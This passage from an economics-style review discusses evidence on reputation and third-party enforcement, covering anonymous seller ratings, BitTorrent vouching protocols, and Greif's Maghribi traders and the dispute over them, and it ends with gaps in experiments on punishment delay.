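Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl studied the effect using a second set of ratings, which were anonymous and had never allowed sellers to answer. Buyers became more satisfied after the change, especially with sellers who had done badly before. Sellers did not leave the site in greater numbers, which suggests that existing sellers tried harder. This study comes closest, of the market evidence here, to showing that freer reporting improves behaviour, though a before-and-after comparison cannot entirely rule out the influence of other changes to the site.

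### Vouching for strangers in file sharing

Piatek and colleagues found that most pairs of BitTorrent users who meet in one swarm do not meet in another, but nearly all users are connected through someone popular. They also found that the software's own incentives achieved little. Their test machines joined thousands of swarms and uploaded at different speeds. Uploading 100 times as much typically only doubled the download speed, so a user lost little by contributing almost nothing. A quarter of the time, a swarm delivered no data.

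Another file-sharing network, eDonkey, had tried recording how much each partner sent and favouring the generous ones, even across different files. Downloads were still slow. Piatek and colleagues suspect that this was because the same partners seldom met again, though they did not measure repeat meetings there. If they are right, eDonkey is a practical example of a scheme that fails because it does not involve third parties.

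Their own protocol lets users vouch for one another. If Ana has sent data to Ben, and Ben has sent data to Carla, then Carla can favour Ana because Ben vouches for her. The protocol allows only one intermediary, so that Carla can judge Ben from her own dealings with him. Ana has a reason to help spread reports of her good deeds, but she would suppress an accusation. An honest newcomer, however, has nobody to vouch for them. The protocol improved downloads when the researchers replayed recorded traffic and when they ran it on a network of research machines. Those trials show that the reports can reach the right users, but not how people would respond, because the machines simply ran the software they were given.

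The same limitation applies to the streaming protocols of Li and colleagues. BAR Gossip assigns partners pseudo-randomly, so users cannot choose whom to exploit. FlightPath (2008) gives users more choice, though they might gain slightly by deviating. In tests it kept the stream running smoothly even when a tenth of the users behaved maliciously. But Li and colleagues programmed the misbehaviour, so the tests show how well the system withstands cheating, not whether it deters users from cheating.

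### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could easily have kept part of the proceeds. The economic historian Avner Greif used letters preserved in Cairo to argue that the merchants formed a coalition. Its members hired one another as agents, passed on news in their letters, and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member.

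Greif also explained why a merchant with no grievance of his own would join the boycott. An agent stays honest to protect his future earnings. A known cheat expects no work from the other merchants, so he has less to lose by cheating again. An employer would have to pay him more to keep him honest, so hiring somebody else is cheaper. The boycott therefore needs no separate penalty for merchants who ignore it.

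Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie re-examined the letters in 2012 and found very few cases that looked like collective punishment. They argued that the traders made considerable use of courts and other legal means. Greif replied that they had misread the documents and that courts were of little help in disputes with agents overseas.

Researchers still dispute whether the merchants feared a coordinated boycott, a lawsuit or both. Counting punishments cannot settle this, because a threat that works leaves few punishments to record. For the same reason, the letters give only limited support to Greif's account, though they make it plausible that merchants cared about their reputations with people they had never dealt with.

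### How deterrence changes with delay

None of these studies varied the time between a defection and its first possible punishment while keeping everything else the same. Gallo and colleagues came closest. Their players waited an average of 11 rounds for a chance to cut a given link in the slow network and two rounds in the fast one. But players in both networks could retaliate in the next round, and those in the fast network also had more chances to form new links. Gallo and colleagues mention an experiment by Cason and Khan (1999) that delayed information about contributions to a common fund. Everyone in such a game is a victim, so the experiment concerns delay but not third parties.

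An experiment could test the theory's deadlines, such as 13 rounds for a single punishment that takes away twice the gain from defecting, when δ = 0.95. Players might stop cooperating well before that, or keep cooperating well beyond it out of habit or decency.

The experiments described here also do not show whether people consider the order of meetings when they decide whether to cheat, because none of them changed only that order.
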